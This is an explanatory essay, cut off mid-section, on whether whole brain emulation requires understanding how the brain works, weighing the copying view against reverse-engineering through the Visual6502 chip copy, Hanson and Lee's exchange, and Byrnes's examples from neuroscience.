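# Does simulating a brain require understanding how it works?

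## What it means to simulate a brain, and what is in dispute

Whole brain emulation is the proposed reproduction of a brain in software. Researchers would record the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, turn the record into a computer model, and run the model so that it behaves essentially like the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the idea as an engineering programme after a 2007 workshop at Oxford University. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopted its definitions in a review of the field. According to a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, computers already run basic models of nearly all the neurons in a roundworm and in a fruit fly, and a human emulation is a few decades away.

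People who want to build such models disagree about how much they must know first. An engineer can copy a machine part by part without understanding its design, as long as the copy has the right parts and connections. Whether someone can copy a brain this way depends on facts about nerve cells and on what "simulate" and "understand" mean.

### The parts of a nervous system

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron collects inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, and these inputs raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along an output fibre (the axon) to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that excites or inhibits the next cell. How a neuron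 responds depends on its shape and on its ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through the membrane.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a large table in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The table may also mark each connection as excitatory or inhibitory. The table omits how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the neurons.

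Synapses also change. Repeated firing can weaken or strengthen a synapse for a fraction of a second or longer. Most learning depends on more lasting changes, called plasticity, which happen over minutes to hours. Over days to months, neurons grow and withdraw some of the small spines and branches that carry their synapses. A model meant to learn therefore has to update its connections as it runs.

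Neuromodulators are signalling chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often slowly and over a wide area. Some seep through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the source, so a wiring map does not show where they act. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008 and expected more to be found. They thought an emulation would probably need to include all of their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception. Glial cells, which biologists long thought only supported neurons, can also excite and inhibit those nearby, though glial cells' internal signals take seconds or more. Researchers have not settled how much of this a faithful model must include. Zanichelli and colleagues list both glia and neuromodulators among the features whose functional importance researchers still poorly understand.

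### Simulation and emulation

In everyday use the two words are interchangeable. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them: a simulation reproduces what a system does outwardly, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. A footnote in their report puts this formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. One rule, f, gives the next state, and another, g, gives the output:

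x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

For a brain, x would hold such things as voltages and synaptic strengths, f would be the update rules that carry the brain from one moment to the next, and g would turn the state into signals to the muscles. Now take a second system with state X and rules F and G. It simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a relabelling of states, meaning that each state of one system corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Two chess programs that differ only in how they number the squares have the same f in this sense. (The footnote also asks of a mere simulation that its states stay close to the original's, which is more than matching outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues drop that condition.)

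Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that produced it. Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

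The definition doesn't specify the level of description. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but ignores the underlying electronics, because they don't affect what the user cares about. An emulation of a brain likewise has to contain all the "relevant" properties, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the choice of these a crucial issue. Public claims often don't address that choice. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a complete fruit fly emulation of over 125,000 neurons in a virtual body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. Its published brain model derives from one by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Mineault explains that every neuron in Shiu's model has the same electrical properties, and that a single constant, found by trial and error, converts synapse counts into connection strengths. Such a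 model copies the fly's wiring and very little about its cells. Whether it counts as an emulation depends on whether the relevant properties include how each neuron responds or only the wiring. To make such claims comparable, Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the range of cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

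Chaos creates a further difficulty. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two copies have nothing in common, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic. By the strict definition, then, nobody could simulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that real brains think despite a good deal of noise. They propose a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model will still drift away from the original, but along a path the original might have taken if its noise had been different. This standard seems reasonable, but it means that nobody can check an emulation by comparing it with the original spike for spike over a long run. A tester has to check whether the emulation's behaviour falls within the range expected of that brain, which requires knowing the range.

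### Knowing the parts and knowing what they are for

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of knowledge about a piece of brain. Component knowledge is knowing how the piece is organised and how it responds to signals, while functional understanding is knowing why it is organised that way and what it contributes to behaviour. They regard the two as logically separate, so scientists could have complete component knowledge and still not understand how the parts produce intelligence.

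Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, illustrated the distinction by using the processor of an early Atari games console as a stand-in for a brain. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from that tracing could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip with methods that neuroscientists use on animals. For instance, they disabled transistors one at a time and found 1,560 that were each needed for all three games, 1,565 whose loss had no effect, and some that mattered to only one game. The transistors in this last group do elementary jobs like adding, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". None of the analyses revealed how the chip reads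 an instruction and carries it out.

The simulated chip ran, but the standard methods of analysis failed to explain how it worked. This supports the claim that someone can know enough to copy a system without understanding how it works. It is weaker evidence about whether a brain would be as easy to copy, because the simulator's builders knew exactly what a transistor does and the chip has only one type. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which respond partly at random, and Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that no technique could yet reconstruct the input-output behaviour of each neuron along with its wiring.

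The example also shows that "reverse-engineer" and "understand" can each mean different things. Jonas and Kording say that the Visual6502 group "reverse-engineered" the chip, meaning that it recovered the wiring. In the dispute about brains, the same word means working out what the wiring is for. Under one test that Jonas and Kording discuss, a scientist understands a brain region when he can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. Under another, which they take from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, he must also say what problem the region solves and by what procedure. Somebody who had measured every update rule in a circuit might pass the first test and fail the second.

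An update rule is itself knowledge of how things interact. Nobody can learn from a list of parts that a particular synapse strengthens when two particular cells fire together. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that scientists can understand the components at the lowest modelled level well enough to simulate them accurately. They add that emulation needs "some functional understanding" to recognise which data are relevant and to test the result, but they deny that it requires understanding the whole brain. Their dispute with their critics is therefore partly about how far above the single synapse the required understanding must extend, and partly just about which of these kinds of knowledge to call "understanding".

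### From tissue to a running model

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning would destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into thin slices and image the slices in enough detail to show individual synapses. The images would record the brain's structure but not its activity, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulated person to have no memory of the period just before the scan. They expect the rest of the person to survive, since patients have recovered with their identity intact from comas and from near-drowning in icy water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

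Translation turns images of the brain into a model. Software aligns the images, traces each cell, identifies synapses and cell types, and estimates from their appearance how strongly and how fast they act. The estimates go into a database, and mathematical models of neurons and synapses supply the update rules. Running the model requires enough memory to hold it, enough processing power, and fast enough links between processors.

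A simulated brain also needs a body and surroundings. One program would simulate the body, converting motor signals into movement and sending sensations back, and another would simulate the surroundings. A robot could replace both programs. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. They also warn against leaving out the spinal cord, which does some learning of its own. An emulation with somebody else's cord might spend months of subjective time learning to move. Including the person's own cord would add little work, because the cord has roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

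Zanichelli and colleagues add a step before these, in which researchers record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. The recordings help set the values that the wiring does not determine, and researchers can later test the model against them.

### A human brain and a particular person's brain

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possible meanings of success in simulating a brain as a series of levels. The early levels are collections of data, and only the later ones are emulations.

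| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
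| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills |

They add three higher levels, which concern filling a human social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original. They largely set these aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

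Levels 4 and 5 are different targets, and people arguing about emulation often switch between them. A level 4 model would act and learn as human beings do without being a copy of any particular person. Typical human wiring might be enough, if the model could then learn. A level 5 model would need the particular synapses that store one person's memories, and an error in it could produce a different person, even if the model still acted and learned like a human. The tests also differ. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

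### The three positions

According to the copying view, component knowledge is enough: if researchers measure the parts, connections and update rules accurately enough, the simulation will reproduce the behaviour of the whole, even if nobody can explain it. According to the reverse-engineering view, functional understanding must come first, because without it researchers cannot tell which details to measure or what has gone wrong when a model behaves incorrectly. Others would train a general network on recorded activity or behaviour (the training route) or simulate the development and learning that build a brain (the growth route), instead of copying the brain.

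Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, compares the programs that the first two approaches would produce. Copying would produce an enormous list of numbered neurons with their properties and connections. Reverse-engineering would produce readable learning algorithms, with variables named for what they do, which someone would then fill with the contents of a particular brain. Byrnes favours reverse-engineering, and stresses that both camps would begin by mapping a human connectome. In a reply to his essay, a member of a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" argues for training a network on data about what a brain takes in and puts out. The member argues that enough of this data carries traces of the structure that produced it, and that the network can recover some of that structure. If it recovers too little, the result is a simulation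 in the narrow sense, like the model of the diary.

The positions differ on how much detail a model needs, and in particular on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that one can predict its larger-scale behaviour without tracking the smaller scale. They also differ on whether a scan and a set of recordings are enough to determine how a circuit behaves, and whether these data would reveal errors in a model of it. Finally, they differ on how much computing power a simulation needs, because a model that includes every detail that might matter takes far more to run than one whose builders knew what to leave out.

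## The case that copying the parts is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom argue for the copying view in a short part of their roadmap headed "Little need for whole-system understanding". To emulate a brain, they write, researchers need a database of all the necessary low-level facts about it, plus the local update rules that change its state from moment to moment. They call this a hypothesis and list the assumptions behind it several pages later. Together the two passages give an argument with six premises:

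1. A computer can calculate everything about brain activity that affects behaviour.
2. Each part of the brain changes according to its own state and the influences that reach it, so the rules for the parts jointly fix what the whole does next, apart from noise.
3. At some scale between the atom and the whole brain, facts about the parts are enough to fix behaviour, and a model can ignore anything smaller.
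4. Researchers can record every part and connection at that scale that makes a difference.
5. They can learn how each kind of part responds, accurately enough to simulate it.
6. Someone can build a computer that runs the resulting model.

If all six are true, a computer that starts from the recorded state and repeatedly applies the rules will behave as the brain would have, whether or not anyone can explain why. Sandberg and Bostrom also list an assumption they call non-organicism, which is that emulation requires only the component parts and their functional interactions, not a total understanding of the brain. But that is the conclusion of the argument, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

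The premise about computability comes from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process computes. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a fixed table of rules. If the thesis is true, and if a brain computes its outputs from its inputs and its present state, then some program can do the same. Sandberg and Bostrom assume slightly less, since they allow brain activity to have aspects that no computer can calculate, as long as these make no difference to behaviour. They add that even if thought depends on quantum effects, as a few theories of mind propose, simulating every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough. Nobody has proved the thesis, though, and it implies only that a suitable program exists. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that running the program might not be feasible.

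The argument also concerns behaviour, not experience. To conclude that an emulation would be conscious, one would also have to assume that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could fill a person's place in society without anyone settling that question.

They describe the behaviour of the whole as "emergent" from the low-level properties. Their example is binding, the process by which the brain joins separate features into a single object or idea. Suppose binding depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm, and the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their networks. A correct and complete simulation of those properties will then produce the rhythm, even if its programmers know nothing about binding.

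Copying also lets researchers substitute computing power for understanding. As Sandberg and Bostrom point out, a more abstract model requires far more understanding. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but the biophysics of cell membranes is complex, and the computations of whole brain areas are probably much more complicated. The computing power required, however, rises quickly as the model becomes more detailed. So a team that doesn't understand a circuit can in principle model it in more detail on a more powerful computer.

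### Two neurons that take turns

A toy model illustrates the step from parts to whole. It has two neurons, A and B, and exactly one of them fires at each step, starting with A. Each neuron's fatigue starts at 0, rises by 1 each step it fires, and falls by 1 (never below 0) each step it is silent. When the active neuron's fatigue exceeds the other's by more than 4, the other neuron starts firing instead.

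| Step | Neuron firing | Fatigue of A | Fatigue of B | Active neuron's fatigue minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | A | 5 | 0 | 5, so B takes over |
| 6 | B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | B | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | B | 0 | 5 | 5, so A takes over |
| 11 | A | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 15 | A | 5 | 0 | 5, so B takes over |

Activity switches every five steps for as long as the model runs. The rules don't specify alternation or contain the number five. A programmer who typed them in without thinking about their purpose would still get the alternation.

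Without the fatigue rule, the difference between the two neurons is always 0, so it never exceeds 4 and A fires forever. A wiring map would not reveal the mistake, because both versions have the same two neurons with the same connections. The argument for copying therefore holds only if the list of parts and rules contains everything that matters to the behaviour in question.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* notes that there is no official list of what an emulation of a real brain must contain. It proposes a minimum of four things: the wiring; some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones; accurate neural activity based on these; and changes in the wiring that result from activity. No existing model has all four.

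### Hanson's argument from signals

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, gives a reason to expect the list to be manageable. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he imagines an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work. He defines an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain.

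Hanson's main analogy is with old software. Someone who wants to use an old program on a new computer can watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new one that works the same way. Or they can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it. Hanson says that doing the same for a brain will require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. He thinks all three will probably be good enough within about a century.

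In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate what scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that explanation is a matter of degree, and that people have already built working replacements for organs they only partly understand. To make an em (a brain emulation), they need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement of cells works at higher levels of organisation. In his scenario, brains are still poorly understood when ems arrive, and he accepts that nobody could then usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks.

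The writer Timothy Lee objected that the software analogy fails because people designed the old computer. Its specification defines which details matter, and an emulator has to reproduce only those. A brain has no specification, so whoever models it must guess which details to keep. Lee expected the small errors in those guesses to grow into large ones, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

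Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, replied that evolution did design brains, in the sense that it selected them over millions of years for particular functions, including processing signals. A signal processor has to maintain a certain relation between its inputs and outputs, but its matter can vary in vastly more independent ways than its signals can. The device would be unreliable if its signals depended on all that other variation, so it must keep them largely independent of its other physical details. Hanson calls this decoupling. Weather has no such function, so nothing has made it simple to model. As evidence that brains are decoupled, he notes that people go on functioning after a knock on the head, or with moderate amounts of drugs in their blood that interfere with neurotransmitters. He also sets a low bar for success, since an emulation that worked like a person on mild drugs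 could still do most jobs.

Hanson's argument gives a good reason to expect that most of the chemistry in a neuron has no bearing on what it signals, but it doesn't identify which part does. His evidence from knocks and drugs shows less than he needs, because a disturbed brain still has all its mechanisms, including those that correct disturbances. The two neurons above also recover from a disturbance. If something raises B's fatigue by 2 when A is three steps into a regular turn, that turn lasts six steps instead of five, and then the five-step rhythm returns. But the pair still needs fatigue to work. A brain's tolerance of drugs may likewise be weak evidence of how it would work with one of its mechanisms missing.

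Hanson had offered artificial ears, which some 200,000 people then used, as proof that engineers can replace a biological signal processor without simulating all its physics. Lee (2011) answered in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that nobody built these by scanning an ear. Engineers already knew how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they designed a new device to do the same job. He seems right about this, which makes the artificial ear a better example of reverse-engineering than of copying. Lee also thought Hanson had changed his position, since finding the "key internal signal dimensions" of a brain means understanding how it works in some detail. Hanson replied that he was asking only for decent models of each cell type. The two were partly using "understand" in different senses, but discovering which of a cell's properties carry signals still means learning something about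 function, if only at the scale of a cell.

Lee's other point was that a computer may be unable to run a model even when all its parts and rules are known. He gave the example of protein folding. Biologists knew the components and the chemistry, but he doubted that computers would predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. He was wrong about that, as DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted most protein shapes accurately since 2020. However, AlphaFold learned from known structures and does not simulate the folding, so its success is little evidence that running the rules of the parts reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Lee also cited the theory of "NP-hard" problems, whose worst cases seem to need an amount of computing that grows explosively with their size. This theory applies poorly to brain simulation. A program that applies local rules does one round of updates per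 time step, and the work in each round may be enormous, but it grows only in line with the number of parts and connections.

### A chip copied from photographs

Engineers have already copied one complicated signal processor, the MOS 6502, without working from its specification. The chip ran early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers, and Jonas and Kording used it as a stand-in for a brain. Most programs that imitate it are emulators of the kind in Hanson's analogy, written from the chip's documentation. Visual6502's *F.A.Q* explains that the team that copied the chip wanted a different approach because such documents are always incomplete, and even the original circuit drawings can differ from what the factory built. The original paper designs had disappeared anyway, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. The team adds that many people know which instructions the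 6502 executes, but almost nobody except its designers understands how the physical chip carries them out.

The team, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman, spent about two months trying to make software trace the circuit from their photographs, but dirt and damage caused errors. James then drew the outlines by hand in his spare time, which took about a month. A program used the outlines to list the transistors and their connections.

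The simulator treats each transistor as a switch that is fully on or fully off. Each wire is high, low or floating, meaning that nothing is setting its voltage. Whenever an input changes, the program recalculates the wires repeatedly until they settle. James, Silverman and Silverman, in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, report that the model was correct as soon as they had finished tracing, without the long debugging that similar projects had gone through. They credit software that let them check their work visually as they went.

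Jonas and Kording used a faster version that ran at roughly a thousandth of the original's speed. They had it start up three games and simulated ten seconds of each, enough for the chip to draw more than 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the team hadn't yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick. Years earlier, volunteers had loaded a version of the copied circuit onto a reconfigurable chip that could run at full speed. According to Visual6502's wiki, they plugged this into an original Atari console in place of the processor, and it ran Space Invaders. It also worked in a Commodore 64, but they couldn't get it to work in one model of Apple II. To make it work at all, they had to match the original's timing delays as well as its logic.

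So the copy worked, and its makers did not need to know how the whole chip executes a program. Besides disabling transistors, Jonas and Kording tried six other methods from neuroscience to gain that knowledge, using complete data of a kind that no neuroscientist has ever had:

| Method | What it found in the chip | Why it didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type, and the groups mixed local and global features of the circuit |
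| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightnesses | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across large groups | Real neurons give the same result, although the chip's parts interact in a very simple way |
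| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed from region to region | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Several true influences between regions | It missed an obvious influence in one game, and said little about what the regions compute |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | It didn't show how the chip processes information |

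The last method came closest, since it picked out signals that engineers know to be important. Yet a researcher who didn't already know what a clock signal was for would have learned only that something in the chip keeps time. Jonas and Kording could compare these results with a description that any student of computer engineering could give: the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers through circuits that add or store them. None of the methods led to that description. Jonas and Kording blame the methods more than the chip's complexity, and suggest that experiments isolating a single computation, such as addition, would have revealed more. Their result therefore doesn't show that a working copy is useless for gaining understanding.

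### Why the chip was easy to copy

The 6502 is an easier case than a brain. The team traced only one type of transistor, which was already well understood, so the tracing supplied nearly everything the model still needed. After tracing a human brain, researchers would still have to measure how its many types of neuron and synapse respond. Transistors also don't learn, so the chip's wiring stays the same throughout its life and the model needed no rules for changing it.

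The team also used what it knew about circuits to repair the data. According to Jonas and Kording, the photographs missed one layer of the chip and with it 1,018 transistors, more than a fifth of the total. The team had traced the other 3,510. The missing transistors were pull-ups, which hold a wire at high voltage until something else brings it down. The team inferred them from the pattern of the surrounding circuit, which it could do because engineers know what a pull-up is for. A brain scan that missed a fifth of some kind of component would be much harder to repair, unless neuroscientists knew equally well where that component belonged.

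Most important, the chip's designers intended it to behave digitally. A real transistor is an analogue device with resistance, leakage and a switching time. The simulator ignores all of these, which works because the designers made sure that such details would not affect any instruction they supported. The simplification can fail when the 6502 is given codes that its designers never assigned a meaning, which it will also respond to. When volunteers tested the full-speed copy, it passed on every official instruction but failed on 16 of the unofficial ones. Visual6502's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* traces such difficulties to circuits that drive the same wire towards different voltages, or that read a wire after nothing is driving it. Some of these codes give different results on different chips.

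Lee and Hanson can both claim support from this. The team ignored much of the physics and the games still ran, which is the decoupling that Hanson describes. But the decoupling held only within the limits that the designers had guaranteed, and the team knew those limits from the documentation, as Lee would have predicted. Nobody has such documentation for a neuron. Evolution could have built on a useful analogue quirk of a cell, whereas a chip designer would have tried to remove it. Scientists also don't know whether a brain divides into nested modules as a processor does, a point that Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes about the same study. Someone copying a brain could build the model without knowing where its modules begin and end, but would then be unable to test each module separately.

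No one has yet repeated the feat with an animal. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wrote in December 2025 that there was no validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons. In its view, the main obstacle has moved from collecting data to building and validating models from that data.

### The understanding that copying still needs

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some functional understanding. They expect a project to gain a broad understanding of many low-level phenomena but to remain far from fully understanding the highest-level ones. It would still need to know something about those higher-level phenomena to test its simulations and decide what to measure next.

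A team that doesn't know which details matter when selecting data can partly compensate by recording more of them and modelling the brain at a finer scale, as long as it has the instruments and computers. It can also proceed by trial and error. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building models of small pieces of brain at several levels of detail and comparing each with the real tissue to find the coarsest that works. But this comparison still requires a judgement about function. They say that a successful emulation needs to match the original only in its "computationally relevant functionality", and somebody has to decide what that is. Their advice on where to begin also takes account of how well function is understood. They recommend the retina, partly because scientists understand it fairly well, and warn that cortical columns and the hippocampus may be very hard to work with while their inputs,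 outputs and functions remain so poorly characterised.

Testing requires less understanding than one might think, although finding a fault may require more. Suppose that a researcher has discovered fatigue in the two-neuron circuit, but has measured the recovery from it wrongly:

- In one faulty model, fatigue never falls. The neurons still take turns, but after the first switch each turn lasts ten steps instead of five. Anyone who has watched the real pair will notice, without any idea of why they alternate.
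- In another, fatigue falls by 2 per silent step instead of 1. Activity switches every five steps, exactly as it should. The error appears only when something disturbs the pair. After the same rise of 2 in B's fatigue that lengthened A's turn to six steps in the correct model, the turn in this one still lasts five.

A tester can detect either error without a theory of the circuit. He needs a record of what the real circuit does, and for the second error he also has to think of disturbing the circuit. The builders of the 6502 simulator could similarly check whether the video output was right. For a brain, the tester would need to know what range of behaviour counts as right, but the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

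When a simulation fails a test, somebody has to find the cause, which with two neurons can be done by reading through the rules. In a model with billions of neurons, an error in one kind of synapse might show up as a seizure, a loss of memory or an odd mood, and without some idea of what the affected circuits do, nobody would know where to look. Defenders of the reverse-engineering view emphasize this difficulty. A copyist's best reply is to test the parts before assembling them, by comparing each cell model with recordings from real cells of that type, then each small circuit with recordings from that circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest something like this when they ask for validation at every stage, from the scan to the finished emulation. Testing the parts would catch many errors, but it would miss a mechanism that matters only when the parts work together.

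The concession doesn't undermine the main claim, because knowing which data to collect and how a circuit normally behaves is much less than knowing how a brain produces thought. It does rule out the stronger claim, which Hanson comes close to making, that good models of each cell type are all the neuroscience anyone needs. It also means that some obstacles can be overcome only through scientific discoveries, which money can encourage but can't produce on schedule. If the copying view were true in its purest form, an emulation project could overcome almost every obstacle by spending more. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that extra money can fairly easily buy more scanning or computing but does less to close gaps in the understanding of neuroscience.

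## The case that the brain must be reverse-engineered first

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a team copying a brain needs some idea of what the brain's circuits do. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks the team would need to understand far more. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he argues that a model assembled from separately measured neurons would probably not behave like a brain, and that its builders wouldn't know how to fix it.

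For Byrnes, reverse-engineering means asking why each feature of the brain exists. Some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex, for instance, have receptors for the hormone oxytocin. He presumes the receptors evolved for a reason, and he wants to know what they do for the mouse and how. Hundreds or thousands of similar questions would follow. Someone copying the brain would skip these questions and just measure how the neurons respond to oxytocin. Byrnes says he would like copying to work, because an emulation that nobody understood would be hard to modify and therefore, he thinks, safer. He doubts that it will work because of particular mechanisms in the brain.

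### Mechanisms that a copyist could miss

When a rat nurses her young, oxytocin makes her milk come in pulses. About 9,000 neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that controls many hormones, produce this oxytocin. They normally fire one to three spikes a second, independently of each other. About every five minutes during suckling, they all fire a burst of 50 to 150 spikes within a few seconds. The burst sends oxytocin into the blood, and the mammary glands release milk. According to *Beyond lactation*, a review of oxytocin research, Wakerley and Lincoln first studied this activity in the 1970s. But nobody could explain how the cells synchronized their bursts, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them.

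Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, reproduced the bursts in a model built up from the properties of single cells. It works as follows:

1. The cells store oxytocin in their dendrites, which in most neurons only receive signals. Suckling gradually makes this store available for release.
2. When a cell happens to fire two spikes within 50 milliseconds of each other, its dendrites release some oxytocin, which makes neighbouring cells easier to excite.
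3. If the stores are large enough, the neighbours fire faster and release more oxytocin, and a burst spreads through the network.
4. The release also raises the level of endocannabinoids, chemicals that weaken the cells' inputs. Between bursts this slows the loss of oxytocin, and after a burst it helps to silence the cells.

With 48 model cells, the bursts came about every four minutes, close to the timing in real rats.

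Suppose a team had copied these neurons without knowing about nursing and left out the release from dendrites. Its model cells would still have fired one to three spikes a second, as the real ones do for most of a rat's life, so the team would have seen nothing wrong. Testing real cells in a dish would probably not have helped either. Rossoni and colleagues note that, with some partial exceptions, isolated tissue had never reproduced the bursts seen in live animals.

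By contrast, Byrnes argues, a reverse-engineer would need to write only that these cells release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling, and could then move on. Reproducing that behaviour from the individual cells took decades, even though the cells were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what they were trying to explain.

But the one-line summary leaves out two effects seen in live rats. A chemical that inhibits the cells can set off a burst, and stimuli that excite them can stop the bursts. The 2008 model reproduces both effects because its cells use up their stores when they fire too much. Nobody could have predicted either effect from the summary. A reader who replied to Byrnes's essay raised the same worry about emulation in general, that a high-level copy could miss subtle behaviour its abstractions don't cover.

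The 2008 model also gives the copying view some support, because Rossoni and colleagues built it from facts about cells and their interactions and did not program the bursts in. However, they tuned its parameters to match the known bursts as well as the cells' ordinary firing, so they needed to know what the whole network did, though they did not need a theory of it before they started.

Byrnes's next example is taste. A rat that falls ill after trying a new food will later avoid it, even if the illness came hours afterwards. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) gave rats saccharin and injected them with a nauseating salt between 1 and 20 hours later. The rats learned to avoid saccharin when the gap was eight hours or less, but not when it was 20. Some trace of the taste must therefore last for hours. Byrnes infers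 that a laboratory that assumes a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds may collect data that make no sense, because the same neuron would respond differently to the same input depending on what happened hours earlier. In terms of the update rule f(I, x(t)), the laboratory would have left part of the state x out of its model.

Byrnes's description of the biology goes beyond what the experiment showed. He says that a new taste activates two molecular mechanisms, one lasting about three hours and the other eight. Adaikkan and Rosenblum did infer two memory traces with those durations, but they found a molecular pathway, involving the enzyme CaMKII, only for the shorter one. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the taste weakened the aversion, but blocking it after four hours had no effect. Byrnes also says that no aversion forms if the illness follows within seconds or minutes,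 but Adaikkan and Rosenblum tested no gap shorter than an hour. For longer gaps, *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* cites an experiment in which animals learned the aversion even when 24 hours separated the taste from the illness.

More recent work suggests that part of the explanation lies in the network. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mice, signals of illness reactivate the brain's representation of the earlier flavour. An accurate enough copy of the brain would reproduce this even if its builders didn't know about it, but they would still have to include whatever stores the memory of the flavour until the illness begins.

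Some neurons also break the usual rules of anatomy by sending signals from their dendrites, which usually receive them. In the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, a single incoming fibre can excite both a relay neuron and a dendrite of an inhibitory neuron, and that dendrite then inhibits the same relay neuron. *Organization of primate amygdalar–thalamic pathways for emotions* describes this "synaptic triad" in the visual pathway and in one from the amygdala. Allken, Chepkoech and colleagues (2014), in *The Subcellular Distribution of T-Type Ca2+ Channels in Interneurons*, explain that the dendrite can send signals locally, without involving the cell body, or in response to activity that starts in the cell body. They expect the inhibitory neuron's function to depend critically on how one type of calcium channel is spread over its membrane.

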